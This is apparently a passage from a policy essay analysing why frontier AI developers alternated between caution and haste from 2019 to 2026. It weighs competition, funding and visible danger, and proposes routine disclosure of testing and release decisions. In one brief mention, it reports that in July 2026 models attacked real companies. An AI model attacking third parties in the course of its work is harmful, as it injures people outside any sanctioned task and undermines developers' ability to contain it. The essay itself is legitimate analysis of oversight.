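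A conflict between two of Anthropic's statements may provide a better test. Its February policy does not require it to pause unless it has a significant lead, but Amodei's promise on the day of the listing had no such exception. The two are compatible as long as Anthropic either trusts its models or is well ahead. If it ever finishes a model it does not trust while a rival is close behind, it will have to depart publicly from one of them, with shareholders watching the share price every day.

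### Maturity, rivals or visible danger

Developers were cautious in 2019 and 2022 and hurried from 2023 to 2025. They weakened a major promise in early 2026, then became more cautious again that summer. This looks a little like the pattern Klepper's account of maturing industries suggests, in which companies have the least freedom when the market is crowded and more once a few of them earn good money. The number of rivals might explain these changes instead, or the danger might have become easier to see.

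The three possible causes, funding, competition and evidence of harm, changed together. In 2019 donors and early investors paid for research, OpenAI had few close rivals, and the harm from language models was hypothetical. By 2024 investors were paying for growth and rivals were close. By the summer of 2026 the leading developers had large revenues, free competitors were months behind, and models had attacked real companies. With only three periods to compare, an analyst can make any one of these causes, or nearly any mixture of them, fit.

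Comparisons within 2026 are more useful, because less changed between February and September. There were about five frontier developers throughout, so the number of rivals can't explain why Anthropic weakened a promise in February and paused training exercises in the summer. That number may be above or below the critical number in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but it was on the same side both times. Maturity explains little either, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies with fast-growing sales. The visible danger changed abruptly in July, and both companies slowed within weeks.

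But other things also changed in July. The incidents had identifiable victims with lawyers, and members of Congress called for hearings. Transformer argues that an executive order in June had already created something close to a licensing system for new models. After July, a developer would have slowed down whether it cared only about profit, because carelessness had become more expensive, or had a safety mission, because it had learned that its models were harder to contain than it thought.

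To separate these two, an observer would need a case where only the developer knew about the danger. Anthropic's month-long delay in training an advanced model, which outsiders learned about from the prospectus, doesn't separate them, because Anthropic was protecting its own technology from theft, and a profit-seeker would do that too.

The table also depends on how cases become public. Companies announced most of the restraint themselves, while most of the hurry is known because employees talked to journalists. The table would therefore leave out a company that quietly kept a dangerous model to itself, or one that skipped a test without anyone complaining. If staff became more willing to talk after 2023, testing would seem to have got worse even if it hadn't. If companies became keener to advertise their caution before selling shares, they would look more careful in 2026 than they were.

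Regular records would help more than further famous cases. Every developer could report how long it tested each model, what it found, and whether it delayed the release as a result. Five developers with four releases a year would then document 60 decisions in three years, including routine ones that get little publicity now. Some delays would follow private discoveries and others public scandals, and only some would come when a rival was close.
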